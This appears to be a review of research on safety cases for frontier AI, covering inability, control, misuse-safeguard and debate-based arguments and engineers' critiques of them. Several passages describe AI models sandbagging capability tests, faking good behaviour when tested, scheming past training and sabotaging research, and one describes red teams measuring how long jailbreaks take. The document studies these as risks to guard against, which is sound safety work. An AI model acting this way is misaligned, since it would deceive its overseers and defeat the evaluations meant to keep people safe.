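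They advise developers to write safety cases for the next generation of models anyway, start early in development, share the cases with governments, and promise not to deploy later generations until a case has passed internal review. They want governments to encourage this, pay for research and help build up outside reviewers. They also warn decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust, which is in some tension with the promise. A company could treat a failed case as a reason not to deploy without treating a passed one as proof of safety, but this only helps if its reviewers reject weak cases.

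### From proposals to sketches

Position papers and sketches overlapped in time more than *Should the AI Safety Community Prioritize Safety Cases?* suggests. That post, on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a wave of position papers followed by a period in which researchers mostly wrote sketches. In the same month as Buhl and colleagues' proposal, Mikita Balesni and 15 co-authors published a sketch about scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its developers. In November 2024 Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for arguing that a model cannot give serious help with cyberattacks.

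Anthropic also published *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024), about models at a higher danger level on the company's own scale. The company called the sketches outlines of the argument and said a full safety case could easily run to hundreds of pages. It set no target for acceptable risk, partly because it did not yet have the information to do so.

Hilton, Buhl, Korbak and Irving published *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* in March 2025, when they already had several safety case sketches to learn from. All four had worked on the cyberattack template. They present safety cases as a way for companies to check particular models against their frontier safety frameworks.

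In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post for AISI about the paper, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues describe a process in which a writer sends a safety case to a red team, whose job is to find faults in it. The red team can send it back or pass it to a decision-maker, who can also reject it. The researchers think safety cases are most useful at present for decisions inside companies, and imagine companies later sharing them with third parties and publishing them in some form.

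The post also gives everyday uses. Engineers deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about robbing a bank could consult a safety case that colleagues had updated throughout development. If someone later posted a way around the model's safeguards on social media, the response team could check whether the case had allowed for it. Older industries maintain safety cases throughout a system's life, and these examples are closer to that practice than a document written just before release would be. They depend on people keeping the case up to date and knowing where to find it, though, and few of the Nimrod's crews and engineers knew that the aircraft had a safety case.

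Hilton and his co-authors leave open how to word the top claim, which notation suits frontier AI, how to quantify confidence, and how far an argument or test for one system applies to another. They also ask whether a capability test may miss what a model can do, either because the testers did not prompt it well or because the model deliberately did badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Either would undermine an inability argument. Feakins and colleagues quote another question from Hilton's paper, about how far current training methods encourage models to deceive.

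The post therefore acknowledges that "we can't yet write full and correct safety cases". Five months earlier, Buhl and her co-authors at the Centre for the Governance of AI had called rudimentary cases feasible. The two statements are compatible, since a rudimentary case can be worth writing without being convincing. But it is important to ask which kind someone means when they say safety cases for AI are already possible.

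Hilton and his co-authors hope to answer many of these questions by writing more sketches and templates. AISI had already set out to be a hub for this work. In a talk called *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Jacob Pfau described using a safety case to decide what to study. His team breaks the argument into the assumptions it needs, the experiments that could support them, and the methods that don't exist yet. A sketch can guide research in this way even if it shows that nobody could currently complete the case, so having a sketch is a poor sign of how close anyone is to a complete safety case.

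More sketches followed in 2025. In January, Tomek Korbak and colleagues outlined a safety case based on control measures. In May, Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving published *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, about training AI systems through debate. Clymer and colleagues published an example safety case about safeguards against misuse the same month.

### Other authors and newer work

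Engineers and software researchers were also publishing on safety cases for AI. In February 2025 Stephen Barrett and colleagues published *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), in which they used Assurance 2.0 to examine how much confidence a decision-maker should have in a case's top claim. Hilton and his co-authors included this question in their list a month later. Barrett's method estimates confidence in the lowest claims and uses those estimates to calculate confidence in the claims above them, so it has to avoid the faults that Graydon and Holloway found in earlier calculations of this kind. In March 2025 Habli and other engineers, several of them from York, published *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which starts from the six decades of practice in older industries.

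In January 2026, Lee, Zhu and colleagues tried to organize the work so far in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. Most of the team is at Data61, part of Australia's national science agency. They say the field has no common vocabulary, so one team's "robustness claim" may differ substantially from another's. They sort claims into three types, arguments into five and evidence into seven, and a real case can mix types. They also offer reusable templates, with patterns for recurring problems.

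One such problem is how to judge a system when there is no right answer to compare it with. A developer might argue that the system is no worse than whatever it replaces, but Lee and colleagues point out that nobody may have certified the old system as safe. Another problem is that a company may build its product on somebody else's model, which can change without notice after the company finishes its safety case. Lee and colleagues apply their approach to an AI system that evaluates tenders for a government. This use is more specific than the ones most sketches consider, and it is far removed from the catastrophic risks that interest AI safety researchers.

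*Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (October 2026) is narrower. It concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and proposes a ledger that records which claims each piece of evidence bears on. Evidence from one deployment does not count towards another, whereas GSN leaves that judgement to the analyst. The stricter rule could catch an engineer who reuses a reassuring test result in a setting where it means little, but developers would have to gather fresh evidence much more often.

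### Counting the papers and their authors

Feakins and colleagues compiled the most convenient list of this literature. Its 13 items are two company policies and 11 research documents. The table lists the 11 research documents by date, with corrected years for three that the original list places in 2025, and shows which of them four frequent authors worked on.

| Date | Subject | Kind | Frequent authors |
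|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Justifying the safety of advanced AI | Proposal | Clymer |
| October 2024 | Safety cases in AI governance | Proposal | Buhl |
| October 2024 | Scheming | Sketch | Korbak, Clymer |
| November 2024 | Inability to help with cyberattacks | Template | Buhl, Korbak, Irving |
| 2024 | Anthropic's three outlines | Sketch | None |
| January 2025 | Control measures | Sketch | Korbak, Clymer, Irving |
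| March 2025 | Safety cases and company frameworks | Proposal | Buhl, Korbak, Irving |
| March 2025 | Reporting AI incidents that threaten national security | Policy paper | None |
| April 2025 | How to test control measures | Research paper | Korbak, Irving |
| May 2025 | Debate | Sketch | Buhl, Irving |
| May 2025 | Safeguards against misuse | Worked example | Clymer |

On the five degrees of adoption, three of these documents mainly recommend safety cases and six sketch them, counting the template and the worked example as sketches. The other two cover related subjects. None is a completed safety case for a real system.

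Korbak and Irving are each authors on five of the 11 documents, and Buhl and Clymer on four each. Nine of the documents have at least one of these four as an author. Hilton is also on four, always with at least one of the others. The 11 documents have 36 authors, 28 of whom appear only once, many of them on the paper about scheming.

A small core of authors can work quickly and keep its terms consistent. It also means the nine papers amount to far fewer than nine independent judgements that safety cases suit frontier AI. If the core authors share a mistaken assumption about how safety cases work, it could easily pass from one sketch to the next.

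The way the list was made exaggerates the concentration, though. Feakins and colleagues call it illustrative, and chose documents that came from AISI, Apollo Research, Redwood Research or frontier AI companies, or that the International AI Safety Report had cited. Selecting papers by institution tends to produce the same authors repeatedly. The list omits papers by Barrett, by Habli and other engineers, and by Lee and colleagues, none of which involved the four frequent authors. Adding these papers would lower their share from nine in 11 to nine in 14, although at least two of the three come from outside the AI safety community.

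The list also cannot show whether output is rising or falling. Its latest research document dates from May 2025, but that may only reflect what its compilers happened to include. The list does not cover work that companies keep private.

Feakins and colleagues also wrote in March 2026 that none of the work they cited on these safety cases had been formally peer reviewed, probably because people in frontier AI work to short deadlines. Some of those papers may have passed review since then. The critique itself appeared that July in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI. Buhl and colleagues thank more than a dozen named people for comments on their proposal, but informal comments usually come from people the authors already know. A journal could have sent the papers to assurance engineers, though peer review would not have guaranteed that the sketches were right.

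### Uptake in international reports

The idea spread quickly despite the small number of papers. According to Feakins and colleagues, two 2025 documents use the papers by Clymer and Buhl to define safety cases. These documents are the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the Singapore Consensus, a set of research priorities. The International AI Safety Report also repeats Clymer's suggestion of reviewing risk cases alongside safety cases.

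These endorsements add less support than you would expect from their number. Clymer and Buhl both justify the method by its use in other industries, and both cite the review by Sujan and colleagues, which noted the lack of empirical evaluation. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this gap, but a reader who finds the idea in an international report would have to follow several citations to learn about it.

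Both reports belong with the recommendations because neither requires a developer to write anything. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also referred to this work in their safety frameworks, where a commitment to write safety cases could affect the release of a real model.

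## How the proposed arguments run: worked examples

Clymer, Gabrieli, Krueger and Larsen set out four kinds of argument in 2024: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. An inability argument has to hold in any realistic setting, even if the model runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of computing power, whereas a control argument relies on measures such as monitoring. A trustworthiness argument relies on the model's own behaviour. A deference argument relies on the judgement of AI advisers, so the developer would first need a trustworthiness argument for those advisers.

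Clymer and his co-authors expected developers to rely on the four arguments in that order as models became more powerful. Trustworthiness is hard to show, partly because testers may never try the rare input that makes a model misbehave.

"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" describes 16 specific arguments and rates each on how soon a developer could use it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would still work for very powerful systems. None got full marks on all three.

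### An inability argument about cyberattacks

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer deciding whether to release a model could argue that the model lacks the skills to make cyberattacks significantly worse.

The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues set no numerical threshold for "unacceptable" because they doubt that anyone can yet measure the risks of frontier AI reliably enough to apply one. Someone has to decide separately from the safety case how much risk is acceptable, taking the model's benefits into account.

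The first step splits cyberattacks into conventional and novel ones. A developer can't test a model for a kind of attack that nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the template therefore relies on the developer to watch for them after release, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline if necessary. It doesn't argue that the model is unable to carry out such attacks.

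Goemans and colleagues list two defeaters for it. The harm could arrive before anyone responds, and the developer has a strong commercial reason not to switch off its own product. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), it can't withdraw the model, because other people have copies. Barrett and colleagues, who used this template in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, point out that if the monitoring might miss something, the developer has to assess the remaining risk by estimating the harm from an attack that nobody can yet describe.

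For conventional attacks, the developer lists "risk models", each made up of an attacker, a method and a target. In the main example, someone with technical knowledge but no security expertise uses the AI to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. Goemans and colleagues would test at least the risk models that require the least skill, reasoning that an AI that cannot help with these is unlikely to be a serious concern in the others. This reasoning would be sensible for a human trainee but is less obviously right for a language model, which may do well at tasks experts find hard and fail at ones they find simple.

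The developer then replaces each risk model with tasks that it can test safely. The template uses two sets of capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to retrieve a hidden string of characters. One set tests finding weaknesses and the other tests exploiting them. Marking is simple because the contestant either retrieves the string or doesn't. The pass mark is based on human performance, so evaluators need to know how non-experts, and the "cybersecurity apprentices" one level above them, would do on the same challenges with only an internet search to help.

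Suppose non-experts solve 3 of 40 challenges and apprentices solve 12. (The figures are invented.) The model solves 7, with an evaluator giving it occasional hints, so the developer can claim that it did not reach the apprentice level. Several other claims have to hold before that result has any bearing on a power station:

- The evaluators got the best out of the model.
- The ways they ran the test cover the ways an attacker could use the model.
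- The challenges and the pass mark reflect what a real attack would take.
- The developer chose the risk models that matter.

The evaluators' incentives could undermine the third claim. If the company is keen to release the model, the evaluators might choose challenges that the model happens to be bad at. The fourth claim is hard to check from outside government, since officials may keep some methods of attack secret.

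The first claim can fail if the evaluators don't try hard enough. To match the most capable attackers, they would have to keep improving the prompts, give the model tools such as a web browser, and train it further on examples of the tasks done well, until more effort stopped helping. Even then, a government's hackers may have better training examples.

The model might also sandbag, meaning that it deliberately does badly on the tests. Further training gives some protection, because the model would have to keep hiding its ability while learning from correct answers. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of such deception. A developer would have to reassess this for each new model.

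The comparison with human skill levels also doesn't account for an increase in the number of attacks. If a model let an apprentice run fifty attacks in the time that one used to take, nobody would have moved up a level. Goemans and colleagues leave this to later work, along with attacks that an AI system carries out by itself.

If the next model solves 14 of the 40 challenges, it has outperformed the apprentices and the developer needs a different argument. The quality of the testing matters more as the score rises toward that level. A careless test probably doesn't change the conclusion about a model that solves one challenge, but if a model solves 11, a slightly better prompt could raise its score above the apprentices'. The developer can set a lower limit to leave a margin for this, but its models will then reach the limit sooner.

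*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) extends the point to control arguments, which also assume that a model's capabilities stay below some level. It predicts that both kinds of argument will fail once systems are advanced enough.

### From red-team effort to an estimate of risk

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) addresses a situation where the inability argument no longer applies. A hypothetical developer has an AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm if it answered every question, and the developer relies on safeguards to prevent this. The paper contains no red-team results from a real system, but real developers were beginning to face the problem. OpenAI had reported that some of its tests put its models close to its own high-risk threshold, and Anthropic had just switched on stronger safeguards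 for a new model.

Unlike Goemans and colleagues, they want a numerical threshold. The top claim is that the assistant adds no more than a set amount of expected harm, measured for example in deaths or dollars a year. The attacker is a novice with less than $30,000 who spends more than two weeks on the attempt. The safeguards include training the model to refuse, software that screens questions and answers, identity checks, and bans for users who keep asking. The developer also pays people who report "jailbreaks", which are ways around the safeguards, and patches known ones every 24 hours. The case combines trustworthiness with control, because refusal training changes how the model behaves while the other measures limit what users can get out of it.

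To test the safeguards, experts first write a set of harmful requests that such a novice would need answered. Red-team members then try to get answers from the assistant. Each answer receives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means it is as useful as the assistant's answer would be without safeguards. The scores produce a curve for each member that shows how many requests they had fulfilled after a given time. The members should be more skilled than the average novice, earn money for succeeding, and own no shares in the company. They can also start with the easiest requests, which a real attacker often could not do, so the test should overstate the risk.

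Actual bans would interrupt the main test and make its results erratic, so the developer instead tells red-team members when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores. A separate red team determines how much time to add by measuring how long it takes to get past the identity checks.

The developer then has to judge whether that much effort would put novices off. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

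R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function p(t) is the chance that a novice who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep going. The integral is therefore the average chance of success. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for one with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds.

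The red team's results affect p(t). Suppose a novice with an unrestricted assistant makes Q requests a day, so that r requests take r/Q days. If the red team needed E(r) days to get around the safeguards for those r requests, a novice facing the safeguards needs r/Q + E(r) days to reach the same chance of success. In this model, the safeguards reduce risk only by slowing people down, because some give up before they get far enough.

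In an invented example, 100 novices make an attempt each year. Ninety give up after 30 days and the other 10 after 90 days. The red team finds that getting a day's worth of answers takes two extra days of evading safeguards. Novices who try for 30 days therefore get only as far as they would have in 10 days without safeguards, and those who try for 90 days get only as far as they would have in 30.

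| Scenario | Chance of success after 30 days | Chance of success after 90 days | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0% | 0.9% | 0.09 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 1% | 4% | 1.30 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0.1% | 1% | 0.19 |

The assistant adds 1.21 successful attacks a year without safeguards (1.30 minus 0.09) and 0.10 with them. If each attack did $1 billion of damage, safeguards would reduce the added harm from $1.21 billion a year to $100 million, which the developer would compare with its threshold. The result depends on the estimates used. If there were 200 attempts a year, the added harm with safeguards would be $200 million, and it is hard to see how anyone would know which figure was right.

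The equations can also make the assistant appear to prevent attacks. If the safeguards were so strong that nobody got any answers, the model would put novices' chance of success at zero, which is lower than their chance without the assistant. This happens because the model assumes that novices keep making the same requests however long it takes, whereas a sensible novice would give up on the assistant and carry on without it. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of their assumptions are false, but say that a developer can make them all conservative. Here the developer could do so by never letting the estimated chance of success fall below a novice's chance without the assistant.

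The red team keeps working after release because many more people can now look for jailbreaks. If its results suggest that the risk will cross the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access. Clymer and colleagues chose the month arbitrarily, then ran a simulation to see whether it was short enough. In the simulation, a universal jailbreak appears that lets anyone use the assistant as though it had no safeguards. The risk then takes three months to cross the threshold because novices need time to finish their attempts, so a developer that acts within a month keeps the risk below it.

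The three-month figure comes from example settings rather than data. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more novices, which seems optimistic if the jailbreak is widely shared on social media. The approach would not work for harm that someone could cause in a few days or with a handful of requests, and Clymer and colleagues leave that problem open.

Writing the argument out claim by claim makes it easy to see how much depends on judgement. Expert assessment is the only evidence listed for several of the main claims, including that the harmful requests are representative and that the inputs to the risk calculation are cautious.

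Another claim is that the assistant behaves in the red-team test as it will in real use. Part of the support is that language models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. This is itself an inability argument, used in a safety case for models that are too capable for such arguments, and it will also weaken as models become more capable.

Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more helpful than having no model. That defence is fair if people use the model to find out where they disagree. For example, two experts who differ over whether safeguards are "robust" may discover that their disagreement is about whether a novice would persist for a month or a year. The defence is weaker if a company takes the final figure at face value.

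### Training a model to be honest through debate

Safeguards against users help little if the model itself is the threat. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and is slightly better at it than people. The risk is that the agent will sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. Buhl, Pfau, Hilton and Irving describe their paper as the first detailed sketch of a trustworthiness argument, and the first sketch to rest mainly on theory about training rather than on test results.

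The agent works in a datacentre with no outside connection. Researchers send the agent a question, it runs for perhaps 12 hours, and it sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the datacentre. Readers may not be able to tell whether the paper is right, which also makes it hard to train the agent by rewarding correct answers.

The proposed solution is to have two AI systems debate the answer during training. One breaks it into smaller claims and argues for them, and the other estimates how likely each claim is to be true. A simulated human judge decides the last and smallest question, and the result determines the systems' rewards. This is meant to make honesty the best way to win, because a judge may be able to settle a small question reliably even when the original one was too hard.

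The argument then needs four claims:

1. Training has taught the systems to play the debate game about as well as they can.
2. Systems that play it that well give wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that fraction small.
4. The agent cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

For the fourth claim, suppose that the agent takes 2,000 actions in one run and that 0.5 per cent of them, or 10, are bad. If successful sabotage takes 50 bad actions, the agent can't succeed in a single run. These figures are also invented. Buhl and her co-authors make the suitably pessimistic assumption that every error is the worst possible one. But the agent must not be able to spread a plan over several runs, so the developer resets the datacentre between runs.

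They list several assumptions that nobody can yet support:

- The systems try their best during training. A system could avoid using certain good arguments so that training doesn't reinforce them. Buhl and her co-authors do not know how to get robust evidence that this hasn't happened, and call it a major gap.
- A dishonest system can't win with an argument whose flaw neither side could find with a realistic amount of computing. They hoped that a new form of debate, which they had not yet published, would prevent this.
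- Small changes in the estimated probabilities don't change the answer. The new form of debate needs this, and they left the box for the evidence empty. If the assumption fails, the debate gives no answer, so the system becomes less useful but not necessarily less safe.
- The human judgements are good enough. Random mistakes should average out over the course of training, but a consistent bias would reward the wrong answers.

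They also have only weak evidence that ordinary training would find the right strategies in a realistic time. Experiments had shown that debate makes judges more accurate when the debaters have information the judges lack, but that result had not carried over to settings where the information gap was smaller.

Buhl and her co-authors conclude that their argument is "not strong with current techniques". They also doubt that the fourth claim would hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, where a few bad actions could be disastrous. The third claim would then fail too, because correcting the system after a mistake would come too late. The sketch might still suit an early system that does safety research under tight restrictions. It became the basis for the alignment section of AISI's research agenda.

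### How much confidence an argument deserves

Even with evidence for every claim, reviewers would have some doubt about each, and the doubts add up. Suppose a safety case depends on six claims, all of which must be true, and its reviewers are 95 per cent sure of each. If the claims are independent, the chance that all six are true is 0.95 to the power of six, or about 74 per cent. Reviewers who don't want to assume independence can add the six 5 per cent doubts to get 30 per cent, so their confidence should be at least 70 per cent. It can't be more than 95 per cent, which it would reach only if the six claims were either all true or all false. With 20 such claims, the first method gives about 36 per cent and the second gives a minimum of zero.

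Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a small part of the cyber template, the claim that a developer could detect a novel attack and take its model offline within seven days. The seven days allow one to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to shut the model down. They gave the three steps sample figures of 60, 90 and 80 per cent, which multiply to 43 per cent. The argument also includes four supporting claims that the evidence and reasoning are adequate. Once they allowed for doubts about those claims, multiplying gave about 20 per cent and adding the doubts gave zero.

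They then calculated that a reviewer would have to be about 99.3 per cent sure of each of the seven parts to be 95 per cent confident in this one claim, whichever method the reviewer used. The complete safety case would have many more parts.

Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but only multiplying needs it. Adding the doubts gives a valid minimum for overall confidence even if the claims are related. The true confidence could be well above that minimum, for example if the same team handles detection, revision and shutdown and tends to do all three well or all three badly.

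It is also unclear where the figures for the separate claims should come from. No laboratory test can settle whether executives would switch off a profitable model within a day, because that is a forecast about people under pressure. Barrett and colleagues had no panel of human experts, so they used 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, instead. They gave the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst and asked for forecasts in up to five rounds, showing them one another's answers between rounds.

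They first tried the panel on 100 questions with known answers from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. The panel was better calibrated than the site's forecasters, meaning its percentages were closer to how often the events happened. This result is encouraging, but the test is fairly weak because a forecaster who gave every event the same average chance could also be well calibrated.

Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel about the eight defeaters in the cyber template. The panel gave seven of them a 62 to 73 per cent chance of being real problems. It gave the eighth, that a model could scheme its way past further training, a 19 per cent chance. They expect that developers would deal with most of these problems before relying on such a case.

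Ten repeat runs gave similar results, and the researchers see this consistency as an advantage over human experts. It would also help an outsider reproduce the calculation. But 50 copies of one model probably have the same blind spots, so they could be consistently wrong, and their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 50 separate experts.

The calculation also penalises thoroughness. Each extra step adds some doubt and lowers the total, so a vague safety case with few steps can score higher than a careful one with many. Graydon and Holloway found the opposite fault in averaging, where splitting up a well-controlled hazard raised the score. Assurance 2.0 lets reviewers adjust the result by hand, but this brings back the subjectivity that the calculation is meant to reduce.

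Barrett and colleagues conclude that the figures are more useful for comparisons than as a measure of confidence in the whole case. For example, a developer could use them to decide which doubt to investigate first, weighing how likely each doubt is to be real and how much it matters against the effort of investigating it. They also recommend having outsiders attack the argument, and cite a case in which outside reviewers found that a missile defence system could launch by accident.

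A developer can also gain confidence by claiming less. It is easier to be sure that the chance of damage above some large sum is no more than a stated percentage than to be sure that a model poses no cyber risk at all. The weaker claim contains a probability, which is easy to confuse with the reviewers' confidence in the argument. Barrett and colleagues compare that confidence to the trust we can place in a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine and has been right 95 per cent of the time.

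Doubt about an argument is therefore different from the probability of a catastrophe. If reviewers are 74 per cent confident that all six claims hold, they see a 26 per cent chance that at least one is false, but the model may do no harm even then. For example, the developer might need three days to detect a novel attack instead of the promised one day, but this would do no harm in a year when nobody attempted such an attack.

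Doubt about the argument still matters a great deal when the claimed risk is very small. Suppose a developer claims a yearly chance of catastrophe of one in ten million, the figure in Buhl and colleagues' illustration, and reviewers are 95 per cent confident in the argument. Suppose the chance is one in a thousand if the argument is wrong. The overall chance is then about one in 20,000, which is 500 times what the developer claimed, and nearly all of it comes from the 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong.

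## How assurance engineers judge the AI safety papers

Assurance engineers began objecting to the AI safety papers early. In an online discussion of the 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues, a reader who had published on assurance cases thought its arguments were good overall but was surprised by how much earlier research it ignored. The reader pointed to work at the University of York, NASA and Waterloo, and to projects funded by Assured Autonomy, a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Most of the safety cases in this earlier research were for systems such as drones and self-driving vehicles.

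One of the paper's authors agreed that it should have included a related work section. The author had focused on AI systems that were about a year old or did not exist yet, and so had not read much about safety cases for other kinds of AI.

They also disagreed about whether anyone could say in advance what evidence a developer should provide. The reader thought not, because a safety case addresses the hazards of a particular system, and engineers have to identify those hazards first. The author replied that Britain has detailed principles for assessing nuclear facilities. The reader answered that those principles cover nuclear technology in a known use, whereas the paper's question about AI agents in general is more like asking whether nuclear fission is safe.

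Later papers cite more of the engineering literature. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, for example, cites a paper on the building blocks of assurance cases. Feakins and colleagues found that every document they surveyed drew on safety-critical engineering in some way, but they object to how the AI papers use it.

### Release decisions and the rest of a system's life

Feakins and colleagues mainly criticize the AI papers for justifying a release after the fact. A developer finishes a model, tests it, and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found nothing bad. They contrast this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout the design. Engineers also test what a bird strike does to a propeller, but such tests are only one part of the safety argument.

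Assurance engineers would like a safety case for an AI model to cover much more of the model's life. It could include what the developer did to keep weapons-related material out of the training data, and whether managers considered, before building a new kind of model, that people might find its reasoning harder to read. They would also like the developer to maintain the safety case until it retires the model.

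This criticism fits the cyber template well. Its argument about conventional attacks bases a release decision on test scores, and would look much the same whatever the developer had done during training. Feakins and colleagues also quote Clymer and colleagues as saying they "specifically focus on deployment decisions".

The criticism fits the debate sketch badly, because that argument is mostly about how the developer trains the model. AISI also defines a safety case more broadly than the criticism suggests, as an argument that a system is safe in a "particular training or deployment context". Buhl and colleagues had told developers to start early in development, and Hilton and colleagues described engineers updating a case as they train a model. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that both papers discuss the earlier stages, but think they do so too briefly. That complaint is fair, since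 it is much easier to advise developers to start early than to write an example of a case that does.

They also object that Hilton and his co-authors divide the work into parts such as a "pretraining safety case", which could hide how decisions at one stage affect another. But engineers divide large safety cases too, and GSN has modules for this. The danger is that the people writing one part rely on a claim that nobody has established in another.

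Their point about organisational culture is stronger. They read Hilton and his co-authors as implying that arguments about culture matter only for less capable systems, and suggest that the opposite may be true. An organisation cannot show that a powerful model is safe by pointing to its good culture, but a bad culture can undermine the rest of its evidence, for example if evaluators feel pressure to choose tests that the model will pass.

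The comparison with aircraft also has limits. One reader who commented on *Safety cases explained*, a LessWrong post, would trust successful test flights more than an abstract argument that the designers had thought of everything, provided that the real flight was like the tests. Ideally, the reader wanted both. Real use of an AI model often differs from its tests, because people find new uses for the model after release and it may behave differently when it is being tested, so there is good reason to want evidence from development as well. But nobody can calculate the effects of most choices in training a model the way an aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker wing spar will change the load a wing can bear, so a developer could document every choice and still not know what the model will do.

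### Hazards, missing arguments and borrowed terms

Engineers normally start by working out what could go wrong. Feakins and colleagues think the AI papers do this too narrowly, because they start with a few dangerous capabilities and a threshold for catastrophe. A sycophantic model, which tells users what they want to hear, could cause psychological harm that falls far below a threshold such as thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues also ask who should decide which hazards count.

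In the March 2026 version of their paper, they argued this further with the example of a model that has learned slightly the wrong goal. They asked whether this becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. It is a hazard from the start by their own definition, and the threshold limits which harms the safety case promises to prevent. The shorter version published in July omits this passage and the one about a risk of infinite severity.

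The AI papers describe "threat models", which Feakins and colleagues treat as roughly what engineers call hazardous events, but they usually don't include a systematic search for hazards. A list of threats that experts happened to think of may be good, but a reviewer can't tell what the experts overlooked.

Feakins and colleagues also found that the cyber template lacks an argument connecting its evidence to the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. CAE allows the argument to be left out when the step from evidence to claim is obvious, but this one isn't, since Barrett and colleagues split it into three steps before estimating its strength.

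Some of their other complaints are weaker, partly because other assurance engineers disagree with them. They criticise Clymer and colleagues' suggestion that regulators read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, because the Ministry of Defence had reviewed risk cases and rejected them. But they also say that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, so the ministry's decision is little evidence of whether a regulator should read both. Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, recommend "counter-cases" that argue the contrary claim, which is close to what Clymer and colleagues suggested.

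Feakins and colleagues say that the phrase "national security safety case", which appears in one of the documents, would surprise safety engineers because safety and security have historically been separate fields. Bloomfield and Rushby want to bring the two together, and cite guidance from a British government security body with the slogan "if it's not secure it's not safe". This seems right for AI, because someone who steals a model can remove its safeguards.

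Feakins and colleagues also dislike the idea of turning safety case arguments into fixed standards, because safety cases are supposed to be flexible. Later in the paper, they recommend industry standards for particular hazards. A regulator could combine standards with flexible arguments, as in railway signalling, where a standard requires a safety case but engineers still have to supply the argument.

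Readers can check most of these criticisms against the papers, which is the main strength of a review of texts. For example, anyone can confirm whether a sketch mentions training data. But a sketch may leave out development because it was meant only to illustrate a release decision. The papers also don't show what AI companies do while building their models, since much of that work is private.

Feakins and colleagues do not describe a scoring method or report independent ratings of the documents, so words like "rarely" and "insufficiently" are their judgement. All three work at York, where GSN began, and they judge the AI papers partly against methods York developed. A reviewer from civil aviation, where prescriptive standards are more common, might have worried less about the lack of a through-life argument and more about the lack of agreed tests.

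### Whether the appeal to other industries fails

The most ambitious part of the critique concerns the reason for using safety cases at all. According to Feakins and colleagues, the two founding AI papers rely on the method's successful use elsewhere. They set out the reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Safety-critical industries have used safety cases.
2. Those industries offer useful techniques that can be carried over to frontier AI.
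3. Therefore, developers should use safety cases for frontier AI.

They add that if AI researchers carry over none of the relevant techniques, the second premise no longer supports the conclusion. The researchers would then be presenting evidence at release under a borrowed name, and should call it something else.

The condition is sensible. A garage owner who tests her air tank once and calls this "the method used at nuclear plants" can't claim those plants' safety record. But she still learns something about the tank from her test, and the AI sketches could be useful even if they had nothing in common with older safety cases. Buhl and colleagues also gave reasons for the method that don't depend on what happened in the nuclear industry, such as that writing an argument down exposes gaps in it.

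The condition also applies only if researchers carry over no relevant techniques, and Feakins and colleagues show that this isn't so. They say that the AI papers use safety case notations and cite established authors, and credit the papers with significant rigour in their evaluation methods. Because the AI papers use only some of the techniques, it matters which ones make older systems safer. The papers have adopted the important part if the benefit comes from writing out the argument, but mostly just the documentation if it comes from finding hazards early and changing the design.

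Nobody has the evidence to settle this, because the first premise is also weaker than it looks. Industries' use of safety cases does not show that safety cases made them safer. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, which Habli wrote with six York colleagues a year before the critique, acknowledges that people adopt safety cases for their "face validity rather than conclusive evidence of their utility". An AI company that followed every York recommendation would therefore be using a method that looks sensible to experienced people but has not been proven to work. The critique gives AI researchers a good reason to stop citing other industries' success so readily, but a less convincing reason to expect better results from copying those industries more closely.

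### An engineer's version of the argument

Feakins and colleagues also drew a GSN diagram to show what they would prefer. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact in a given operational context. Below this, the argument covers two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others, and output that helps someone with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For each event, the developer argues that controls are sufficient during development, at release and afterwards.

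The evidence comes from existing AI research, with the results left blank. These are some of the entries:

| Hazardous event | Supporting claim | Evidence the developer would supply |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN output | Steps taken before training limit what the model can say | Filtering the training data cut harmful outputs by X% compared with earlier models |
| CBRN output | Written rules for the model limit harmful answers | Red-team members worked for more than X hours before they got around the safeguards |
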